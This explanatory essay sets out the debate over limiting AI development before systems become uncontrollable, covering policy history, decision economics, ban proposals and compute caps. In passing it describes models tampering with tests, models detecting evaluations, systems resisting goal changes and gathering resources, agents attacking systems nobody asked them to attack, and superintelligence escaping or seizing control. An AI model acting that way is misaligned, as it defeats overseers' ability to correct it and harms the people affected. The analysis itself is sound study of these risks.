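# Arguments for Limiting AI Development Before Systems Become Uncontrollable

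## What limits on AI development are and how the question arose

Limits on AI development are rules that restrict which AI systems people may build, what they may use them for, or how fast the systems may become more capable. A few are already law, but the most disputed are proposals about systems that do not exist yet. Supporters argue that governments and companies must settle the limits while people can still correct and shut down every AI system they run, because the limits would achieve little once nobody could enforce them. Opponents reply that rules written for hypothetical systems hold back useful ones and would benefit rivals who ignore them.

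### How the systems work

Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, engineers start with random parameters and feed the network text with the next piece hidden. A computer compares the network's prediction with the actual next piece and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of predictions, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, and its parameters encode a good deal of information about the world.

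A second stage, post-training, turns this predictor into something people can use. People write or rate sample answers, and the network practises on tasks with checkable results, such as programs that must pass a set of tests. The computer strengthens whatever led to high scores. Improvements come increasingly from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

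Developers choose the data, the scoring and the amount of compute (the computing power used to train or run a model), then test the resulting model. They don't write its behaviour line by line. Compute matters to regulators because outsiders can count chips and electricity more easily than ideas. The finished parameters are stored in a file, which many companies keep on their own servers while selling access to the model. If a company publishes the file instead, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it, but nobody can recall it.

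A model by itself only produces output such as text. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. Developers build one by putting a model in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes an action, such as a command to run or a web page to open, and the software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the task is finished. While a chatbot's mistake gives someone a wrong answer to read, an agent may delete a database by mistake before anyone looks at the log.

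### Alignment, loss of control and superintelligence

Alignment is how far a system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is a failure to match those intentions. Misalignment can arise in training because the behaviour that scores well is sometimes only close to what the developer had in mind. A model that practises on programming tests may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests. Barten and Yampolskiy (2023) imagine a more extreme case in *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever*. Someone asks a powerful system for a universal vaccine against a virus that mutates in humans. The system works out that fewer humans would mean fewer mutations, and designs a vaccine that also reduces fertility. Misalignment differs from misuse, in which a system does what a malicious user wants.

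Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system they want to stop. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Bengio and colleagues treated it as a hypothesised risk in February 2026. ASIS adds that regaining control could be very expensive or impossible.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. At the end of September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to rebrand AI in general as "Super Intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). A US government document with that phrase in its title may therefore be about ordinary software.

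Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, which then speeds up further progress. It ranges from engineers using a model to write code faster to models running the whole research process. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, says progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build its successors.

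### Three meanings of "uncontrollable"

A system can be uncontrollable because it resists correction. Barten and Yampolskiy reason that a sufficiently capable system with a goal would act to block any change to that goal, since the change would make the current goal harder to achieve. It would also tend to gather resources, which are useful for almost any purpose. The argument doesn't depend on malice or a survival instinct, but it does assume a system that holds one goal steadily and can plan around its operators. Researchers have not settled how far trained models fit that description. Developers still routinely retrain models to change how they behave.

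A perfectly obedient system may still be too fast or too opaque to supervise. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) compares the human overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a disease in which patients fall because they cannot sense the position of their limbs, even though their muscles work. Similarly, an operator can have a working off switch but lack the information to decide when to press it. Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

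People can also lose control of a system by becoming dependent on it. The system follows instructions and its operators understand it well enough, but switching it off would do more damage than leaving it on. Suppose hospitals, banks and power companies hand their daily work to AI systems and let go the staff who knew how to do it by hand. A government that later found a flaw in those systems could not simply turn them off. No single decision creates this dependence, so it is hard to say when it has become too late to prevent it.

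The distinction matters for policy because better alignment methods would help against resistance but do almost nothing about dependence. The obvious remedy for dependence is to keep trained people and fallback systems. Addressing opacity requires tools to inspect models and time to develop them.

### Kinds of limits

One way to sort limits is by their object:

- A **development limit** is a rule on what people may build or train. Senator Bernie Sanders's push to make the most advanced AI illegal, which Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, sets against the companies' milder plans, is one.
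- A **use limit** is a rule on what people may do with an existing system. The European Union's AI Act forbids social scoring, in which someone rates people by their behaviour or character and treats them unfairly for a low rating.
- A **pace limit** is a rule on how fast capabilities may advance, with no final ceiling. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes "speed limits" in law to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

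In this debate, pacing means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. A pause is a temporary development limit that halts some work, usually the training of models above a certain level. Amodei wants outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, to have ongoing, employee-like access to AI companies so they can check that the companies keep to an agreed pace.

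Limits also differ in the reasons for having them. The ban on social scoring is an ethical limit because it rests on a view of what nobody should do to people. Security limits guard against weapons, dangerous capabilities and loss of control. One example is the mandatory safety testing that Amodei requested in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Social limits protect jobs or the distribution of wealth. A rule that a firm must negotiate with its staff before replacing them with agents would be an example. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks slightly differently. IISD, a policy institute, lists their categories as malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks to labour markets and human autonomy. Most of the security case for limits is based on malicious use and malfunctions, while most of the social case is based on systemic risks.

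People can support the same rule for different reasons. A cap on training compute appeals both to someone who fears loss of control and to someone who fears mass unemployment, but only the first would lift it once alignment was solved. Some limits, whatever the reason for them, are red lines, which absolutely forbid a use or behaviour of AI, whatever its benefits.

### From Wiener to the pause letter

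The fear that machines will escape their makers' control is older than computers. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave it a technical basis in a December 1959 lecture, which the journal *Science* printed the following May. He disputed the belief that a machine can do only what its maker put into it and therefore always remains open to correction. His evidence was a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it, with tactics that could be unforeseen.

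Wiener then applied the same technique to nuclear war. No machine could learn from real experience of such a war, so its builders would have to train it on war games. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might sacrifice national survival to win on points. He concluded that when people cannot intervene in time, the goal they give a machine must be what they really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Wiener did not ask for a ban, but he rejected the assumption that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better. Later arguments about pace start with much the same objection.

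The argument about self-improvement came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how people can control it. Barten and Yampolskiy quote this condition.

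Supporters of limits often cite this passage, though Good himself thought that human survival depended on building the machine early. He also thought it would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. The missed forecast is a reason to distrust dates in this field, but it does not weaken the argument, which contains no date. A more serious problem is that the argument, in this short form, leaves open whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

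In 2000, Bill Joy, a computer scientist and cofounder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* for "relinquishment", by which he meant that people should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous, even if that means leaving some knowledge unpursued. He was thinking of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, whose products might copy themselves and spread beyond control. As a precedent, he cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which a treaty extended to other countries in 1972. He admitted that compliance would be harder to check this time, because companies were developing the new technologies for sale. In *Promise and Peril*, published that October, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that these developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

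The question reached a mass public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and of Elon Musk. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover all key developers, and if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue. The letter gave both social and security reasons for the pause, including propaganda, the automation of fulfilling jobs and the loss of control of civilisation.

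No leading laboratory announced such a pause. Amodei, whose company was among those the signatories addressed, still thinks the idea "made little sense" at the time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study during a pause. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but it is weaker against the rest of the letter. The signatories also wanted time for new regulators, the tracking of large stocks of computing power and rules on liability, and legislators could have worked on those without better models to examine.

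Three years later, in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. On 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace, citing among other things an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. Berkowitz reports that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that other technology leaders objected to the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

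Models had changed a great deal since GPT-4. That summer, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra made advances on ten major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached frontier-level performance, as Axios reported. By November, Amodei was describing AI as surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain".

### Where the positions part

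Some people now want a ban on superintelligence. Others, including Amodei, would let development continue under red lines and pacing. Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A looser group worries more about particular harms than about how capable the models become, and asks for ethical limits on what AI may do to people, limits on weapons and military use, or social limits that protect jobs and incomes. Other people oppose early limits. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argues that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. According to Axios, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta fear that concentrated control over AI would empower a small group of gatekeepers.

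These positions overlap. A person can support a ban on autonomous weapons and oppose any cap on training. Much of the disagreement is about three questions that evidence can at least partly answer. The first is whether human control over AI systems is already slipping, or whether the recent failures are faults that engineers can fix as they go. The second is what early limits cost and achieved when governments and scientists set them for other technologies. The third is whether limits can hold among rivals, when each company and each country may gain by continuing while the others stop. Amodei limits his own proposal because of this rivalry. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, and that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow by more.

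## The argument for acting early

People who want very different limits on AI often share one argument for setting them soon:

1. Some of the harms that AI could cause are permanent.
2. The means of preventing them weaken as the technology spreads.
3. Rules take years to make.
4. Therefore, governments that wait for proof of harm may act too late.

Deaths cannot be undone, and people might never recover from a loss of control over AI. Less dramatic steps can also be irreversible. For example, nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a rule against releasing dangerous ones has to exist before someone releases one.

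The claim about spreading is only partly right. Dependence on AI does make faults harder to repair because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, fixing a widely used model disrupts the work of people who rely on it. But they also estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, which keeps the number of developers small. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Governments may therefore keep their influence over the newest models for some time while losing influence over last year's models.

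There is better evidence that AI develops faster than legislation. Major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that trend continued, agents could complete tasks more than thirty times as long by the end of a three-year legislative process. A rule can also go out of date while legislators are still writing it. Some existing rules use training compute to decide which models need closer supervision, but developers have since found that they can improve a trained model's results by giving it more compute while it works on an answer.

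The conclusion is modest. It is a reason not to demand proof first, but it does not tell a government which limit to choose.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology policy researcher David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but cannot yet foresee what harm it will do. By the time they find out, industries and daily habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

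Collingridge's dilemma only partly supports early limits, because acting early means acting before people know what harms a technology will cause. Strict early rules about dust from cars would not have reduced traffic deaths or exhaust fumes. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this problem, so he recommended decisions that are easy to reverse and systems whose errors do limited damage. People can then still change course when they learn more. For AI, this favours offering a new model through the developer's own servers over publishing the model file.

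Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". In the 2026 edition of their report, they warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. The UN panel stresses the second risk, that by the time policymakers have the evidence, it may be too late to use it. Supporters of limits tend to prefer the UN panel's version, but Bengio and colleagues' version is more accurate because it includes the risk that a bad rule can outlast the reasons for it.

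Evidence about AI arrives slowly, partly because developers keep much of what they know to themselves. Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so a test that finds no problems may not predict how they behave in ordinary use. Even the people who collect the evidence have trouble keeping up. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they were publishing an update between editions because a yearly report could no longer capture the changes.

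### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a rule for making decisions under this kind of uncertainty. Its weak form holds that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm. Governments adopted a version of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which applies to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage and covers only cost-effective measures. The weak form does not specify how likely the harm must be or how much people should give up to avoid it, so someone could accept it and still reject every current proposal to limit AI development.

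The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to introduce a technology, who must first show that it is safe. A group of 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists endorsed a principle of this kind at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, in January 1998. Applied strictly to AI, it would probably stop every frontier model, because computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid specific harmful behaviours, according to Bengio and colleagues. The principle would then limit development until the science improves, however long that takes.

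Critics call the principle vague, and neither form of it helps much with a decision about a particular model. That decision requires weighing the drawbacks of a delay against its benefits.

### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out how to make this comparison while studying wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a developer could build on now or later but could never restore. They showed that when people expect to learn more about the land's value, leaving it alone for now is worth more than a simple forecast of costs and benefits suggests, even to someone who doesn't mind risk. The extra is an option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists use the narrower term "quasi-option value" for the gain from information that arrives during a delay. According to the OECD,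 quasi-option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn.

Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it earns 10 in each of two periods. If it is not, using it causes an irreversible loss of 100. A government can allow it now or wait one period.

| Choice | If safe (90%) | If unsafe (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | 20 | −100 | 8 |
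| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then proceed | 10 | −100 | −1 |
| Never proceed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Proceeding now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. Waiting gives up the first period's earnings, but if the government learns whether the technology is safe, it can proceed only if it is, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the government learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same gamble with one less period of earnings. Its best option is then to abandon the technology and get 0, so it should have proceeded at once.

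Waiting is worth 9 and proceeding now is worth 8, which is a narrow margin. Compared with proceeding now, waiting forgoes an average of 9 (a 90% chance of earning 10) and avoids an average loss of 10 (a 10% chance of losing 100). If the chance of harm were below about 9%, proceeding now would be better. The quality of the information matters even more. Suppose that research during the wait never flags a safe technology as dangerous but sometimes misses a dangerous one. Waiting is then better only if the research detects more than 90% of dangerous technologies. If it detects half of them, waiting is worth 4, compared with 8 for proceeding now.

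The argument for acting early depends on what people could achieve with the extra time. Supporters of a slower pace would use it for alignment research and better tests, so their case is only as strong as the prospects of that work. A pause without such work would have drawbacks and no benefit.

### A model of gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman extend this reasoning from one yes-or-no decision to a whole economy. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. They suggest secondary education as a real example, since schools might be unable to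 remove language models even after finding that they harm learning.

Nobody in the model knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a random time with a constant rate λ, so the probability μ that a disaster lies ahead falls as years pass without one, according to dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ). Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration uses a starting probability of 20% and an average wait of 20 years for any disaster. With those numbers, μ drops to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

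A planner who cares about total output minus damage should move a sector to the new technology when

α·Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)·Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Here Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is the planner's discount rate. The symbol α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, δ is the damage it would do there after a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The left side is the extra output from switching today. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck after a disaster, including the output the sector would forgo from the old technology.

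As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology pulls ahead of the old one, so the condition becomes true for one sector after another, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption is slow at first and accelerates later. In the illustration, half the sectors could not switch back, and damage ranged from one to five times a sector's gross output. With the old technology growing by 2% a year, full adoption took about 40 years if the new one grew by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grew by 3.8%.

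In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Damage grows with capability, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger share of the total, so missing a few early years matters less. This result depends on the damage being large. If a disaster would do less damage in a sector than the new technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, although a gradual start can still be best.

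Under the formula, caution has no benefit if every sector could switch back, because η, and therefore the right side, would be zero. Each sector should then adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption can be optimal if regulation can prevent misuse directly.

In the model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media company. One remedy is to tax firms in each sector by the amount of expected damage they ignore. A cruder remedy is a temporary ban on using the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

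The figure of 40 to 60 years is an illustration and a poor guide to policy. The starting probability, for example, is simply twice the median answer from a survey of AI experts about existential risk. More fundamentally, the model treats a year without disaster as evidence about a single technology whose dangers grow in scale but are otherwise fixed from the start. Frontier AI systems change in kind from year to year, so a year without disaster from chatbots is weak evidence about the safety of agents. That would justify more caution than the model recommends. On the other hand, the model assumes that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, which many engineers would dispute.

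### Precaution against precaution

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle, which requires regulators to avoid even unproven harms, forbids every option, including doing nothing. Refusing a new drug can harm the patients it would have helped, and closing nuclear plants can mean burning more coal. Sunstein thought people believe the principle guides them because they notice some risks, often the vivid ones, and overlook others. The philosopher Max More raised a related objection and proposed a "proactionary principle", under which anyone who wants a restriction must count what people would lose from it, including opportunities.

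This is a convincing objection to the strong form. It is weaker against the argument from option value, which already includes the losses from waiting. In the two-period example, delay loses 9 and is worthwhile only because it prevents a loss of 10. Sunstein himself accepted that people should pay something extra to keep their options open when a harm would be irreversible. Still, supporters of limits cannot assume that delay is the safe choice, because some of its harms are also permanent, such as the deaths of patients whom faster medical research would have saved. The same calculation should include these harms.

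### Learning by deploying

Another objection is that engineers learn how a system fails only when people use it, so a pause would leave everyone as ignorant as before. Amodei made a related complaint, that researchers could learn little about alignment from the models of 2023. Research on deployed systems supports the objection to some extent. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models adjusted to sound warm or empathetic had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models. In a separate medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

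The objection exposes an assumption in the original theory. Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land, which he called "independent learning". If people can learn only by going ahead, waiting gives them no new information.

But governments can also choose how much to deploy. Suppose that, in the two-period example, a trial at a tenth of full scale shows whether the technology is safe, and that earnings and losses shrink to a tenth. A safe technology earns 1 in the trial and 10 afterwards, while an unsafe one loses 10 before the government stops it. The trial's expected value is 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.9, which is almost as good as waiting for free information and better than immediate full deployment.

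*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents the same idea in a more general form. In its model, a firm learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass, and it can't scale back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each policy by how society would fare with the firm that would make that policy's result worst. They prove that, by this standard, no policy does better than a simple cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as new information arrives. To set the cap, the regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself.

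The firm can go slower than the cap. Since it accepts more risk than society does, it will hold back only when it sees a good reason to keep its options open, and society benefits from that caution too. The model can also allow for repairs, so that a dangerous technology may become safe as people work on it, although repairs get harder at larger scale. Time then has some value even if it brings no new information.

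A speed limit answers the objection for harms that grow with scale, such as bad medical advice or lost jobs. It helps less when a small trial can cause the full loss, as a single copy of a system that escapes its operators may do. In the arithmetic above, a trial that risks the whole 100 is worth 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 100 = −0.1. People would have to learn about such systems in isolated tests, despite the weaknesses of those tests.

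Making companies pay for damage after deployment can't replace prevention unless a court can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay for it. Some economists favor this approach because nobody needs to predict the harm in advance. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that after-the-fact tools, particularly liability, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. But Bengio and colleagues doubt that existing liability law can reliably assign responsibility for harm from AI, since that responsibility is spread across developers, application builders and users.

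### Safeguards that postpone failure

One objection comes from philosophers who accept that AI is dangerous. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that safety work may make the expected outcome worse. They compare it to handing chalk to a rock climber who is four feet above the ground and certain to fall. The chalk improves her grip and lets her climb higher, so the fall kills her instead of breaking a few bones. Safeguards would similarly make the expected outcome worse if a serious failure is certain, if failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and if safeguards mean that AI is more powerful when it first fails.

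Some evidence supports the link between safeguards and power. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies could not rule out in 2025 that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Without those safeguards, the companies might have held the models back.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than danger grows, as an optimist might hope, and so prevent disaster. They argue that every safeguard depends on people and devices that make mistakes, which limits how reliable it can be. Safety also takes precision while destruction does not, just as the centre of a dartboard is far harder to hit than the wall. If AI systems helped to build the safeguards, safety might roughly keep pace with danger, but a single lapse could still cause disaster, and a later lapse would do more damage. They raise similar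 doubts about plans to limit the damage after a failure.

These are reasons to expect that safeguards will be imperfect, but they are far from showing that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Suppose that safeguards doubled the damage of the first such event but reduced its probability from 100% to 40%. The expected damage would fall by a fifth, so the safeguards would be worth having. Cappelen and colleagues also respond weakly to the suggestion that people learn from failures. They argue that if safeguards make one round of AI development worse, they make every round worse, but this assumes that the lessons of one failure do not change the next round. In a footnote, they admit to having no decisive argument against the idea that one bad failure might end AI development permanently.

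Even if the argument succeeds, it is a poor objection to early limits. It counts against measures that let developers continue to more powerful systems, which an early limit would prevent. Cappelen and colleagues list bans on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the possible consequences of their view. The argument is stronger against pacing, which slows development but sets no final ceiling. If failure is certain, reaching the same level of power more slowly delays the failure without making it less deadly.

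## The case for banning superintelligence

People who expect the first serious AI failure to leave no chance of recovery see little benefit in merely slowing development. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, so governments should forbid people to build one. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, calls for a similar ban in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) but is less certain of the outcome. He thinks a superintelligence might even treat people well, but he objects that people would no longer have any say in whether it did.

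### Why control might fail

The argument starts with training, in which developers strengthen whatever behaviour scores well. Many different goals could lead a system to behave well during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it produced people who like sweet food and sex. Those tastes served reproduction well until people invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. A superintelligence would have far more options than any system in training, so its good behaviour in training would be weak evidence of what it would do later. Developers also cannot settle the question by inspecting the network. According to Aguirre, they are not much better at reading its parameters than at reading thoughts by peering into a brain.

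The comparison with evolution is limited because natural selection has no foresight, whereas developers test a model, notice faults and retrain it. Evolution shows that a selection process can produce goals other than the one it selects for, but it doesn't show how far an AI system's goals would be from those it was trained to have. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even goals close to the intended ones would probably be fatal, because most goals would be better served by using the world's matter and energy for something other than keeping people alive.

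Proponents of a ban then argue that people could not correct the mistake afterwards. As Barten and Yampolskiy argued, a system with a goal has a reason to protect it. A superintelligence would be better at protecting its goal than its operators would be at stopping it. Aguirre also expects such systems to work hundreds of times faster than people. Even at a hundred times human speed, a system would do more than six months of work while its overseers were away for a weekend.

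Aguirre calls such a system "inherently uncontrollable" because people could neither understand nor predict it, but unpredictability alone doesn't make a system uncontrollable. People can switch off a strong chess program even though they can't predict its moves. Unpredictability is dangerous when a system also has goals of its own and can act on them without permission. Aguirre's proposal allows for this, since he objects to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He would encourage "Tool AI", powerful systems that lack the full combination. Autonomy is the hardest of these properties to keep out, because a customer can often turn a model into an agent.

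Competition pushes companies and governments to build the full combination anyway. Aguirre says companies hope to capture a large part of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human labour, and governments fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. A developer who believes in the danger can still reason that stopping would only give the lead to someone less careful. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Aguirre disagrees, arguing that if nobody can control a superintelligence, it will take power from whoever builds it, so no country gains by building it first. He adds that many of the dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment, since an obedient superintelligence could concentrate power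 in a handful of companies.

The last step in the argument is that there may be no second attempt. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that every system people can safely test is, by definition, too weak to defeat humanity. The methods that worked on those systems would have to work the first time on a system strong enough to win. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot retrieve for repairs.

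This step depends on how capabilities grow. If they rise gradually, and several systems of similar strength can check one another, an early failure might be terrible but survivable, and people could learn from it. If recursive self-improvement produces a large jump within weeks, developers would not get that chance to learn.

Prohibitionists argue that nobody should build superintelligence until someone has shown how to control it. The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition that should not be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Requiring scientific consensus applies the strong precautionary principle to one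 kind of system. Requiring public support makes consent a separate condition; without it, the ban would stay in place even if every scientist thought superintelligence was safe. The Statement does not specify who would decide when the conditions are met.

### Caps on computing power

A ban needs something inspectors can measure. In *Chapter 8* (2025) of his essay, Aguirre argues that compute is the best candidate. Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, but advanced AI chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make, and auditors can count both the chips and the calculations. He compares the chips with enriched uranium, but thinks they are easier to manage because manufacturers can build locks into them. These locks could stop a chip from running outside an approved location or connecting to unapproved chips. They could also require a fresh licence after a certain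 number of calculations, so a regulator could switch off a model by withholding the licence.

Aguirre wants to cap both the compute used to train a system and the speed at which it runs. The 2025 edition of his essay sets the caps at about 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running. The speed cap is meant to stop a system from thinking much faster than its overseers can follow.

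MIRI researchers published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster would be little use for breaking the cap, but checking that rival states comply is a harder problem.

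The table compares these caps with the threshold in a US bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The times are calculated for chips running at 40% of their peak speed.

| Proposal | Training threshold (operations) | Effect above the threshold | Time to reach it with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Ban | 3 days |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ | Pause until new rules exist | 1 month |
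| Aguirre's cap | 10²⁷ | Ban | 8 years |

The strictest threshold is a thousand times lower than the loosest. Aguirre would still allow large models, while MIRI would stop developers from training anything near today's frontier because, it argues, nobody knows where the danger begins.

Any fixed cap also becomes looser over time, because researchers find ways to get the same results from less compute. If the compute required fell by two-thirds each year, after six years 10²⁷ operations would be enough to do what once took about 700 times as many. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict the research itself. MIRI's draft restricts research, which brings it close to the "relinquishment" of knowledge that Bill Joy proposed in 2000.

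### Two bills in September 2026

Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence when he announced his plan on 3 September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would permanently forbid people to build or deploy systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

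Under Sanders and Casar's plan, work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would stop at once. It could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call, they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the plan, proposes a "corporate death penalty" for companies, a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

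The bill would also ban systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

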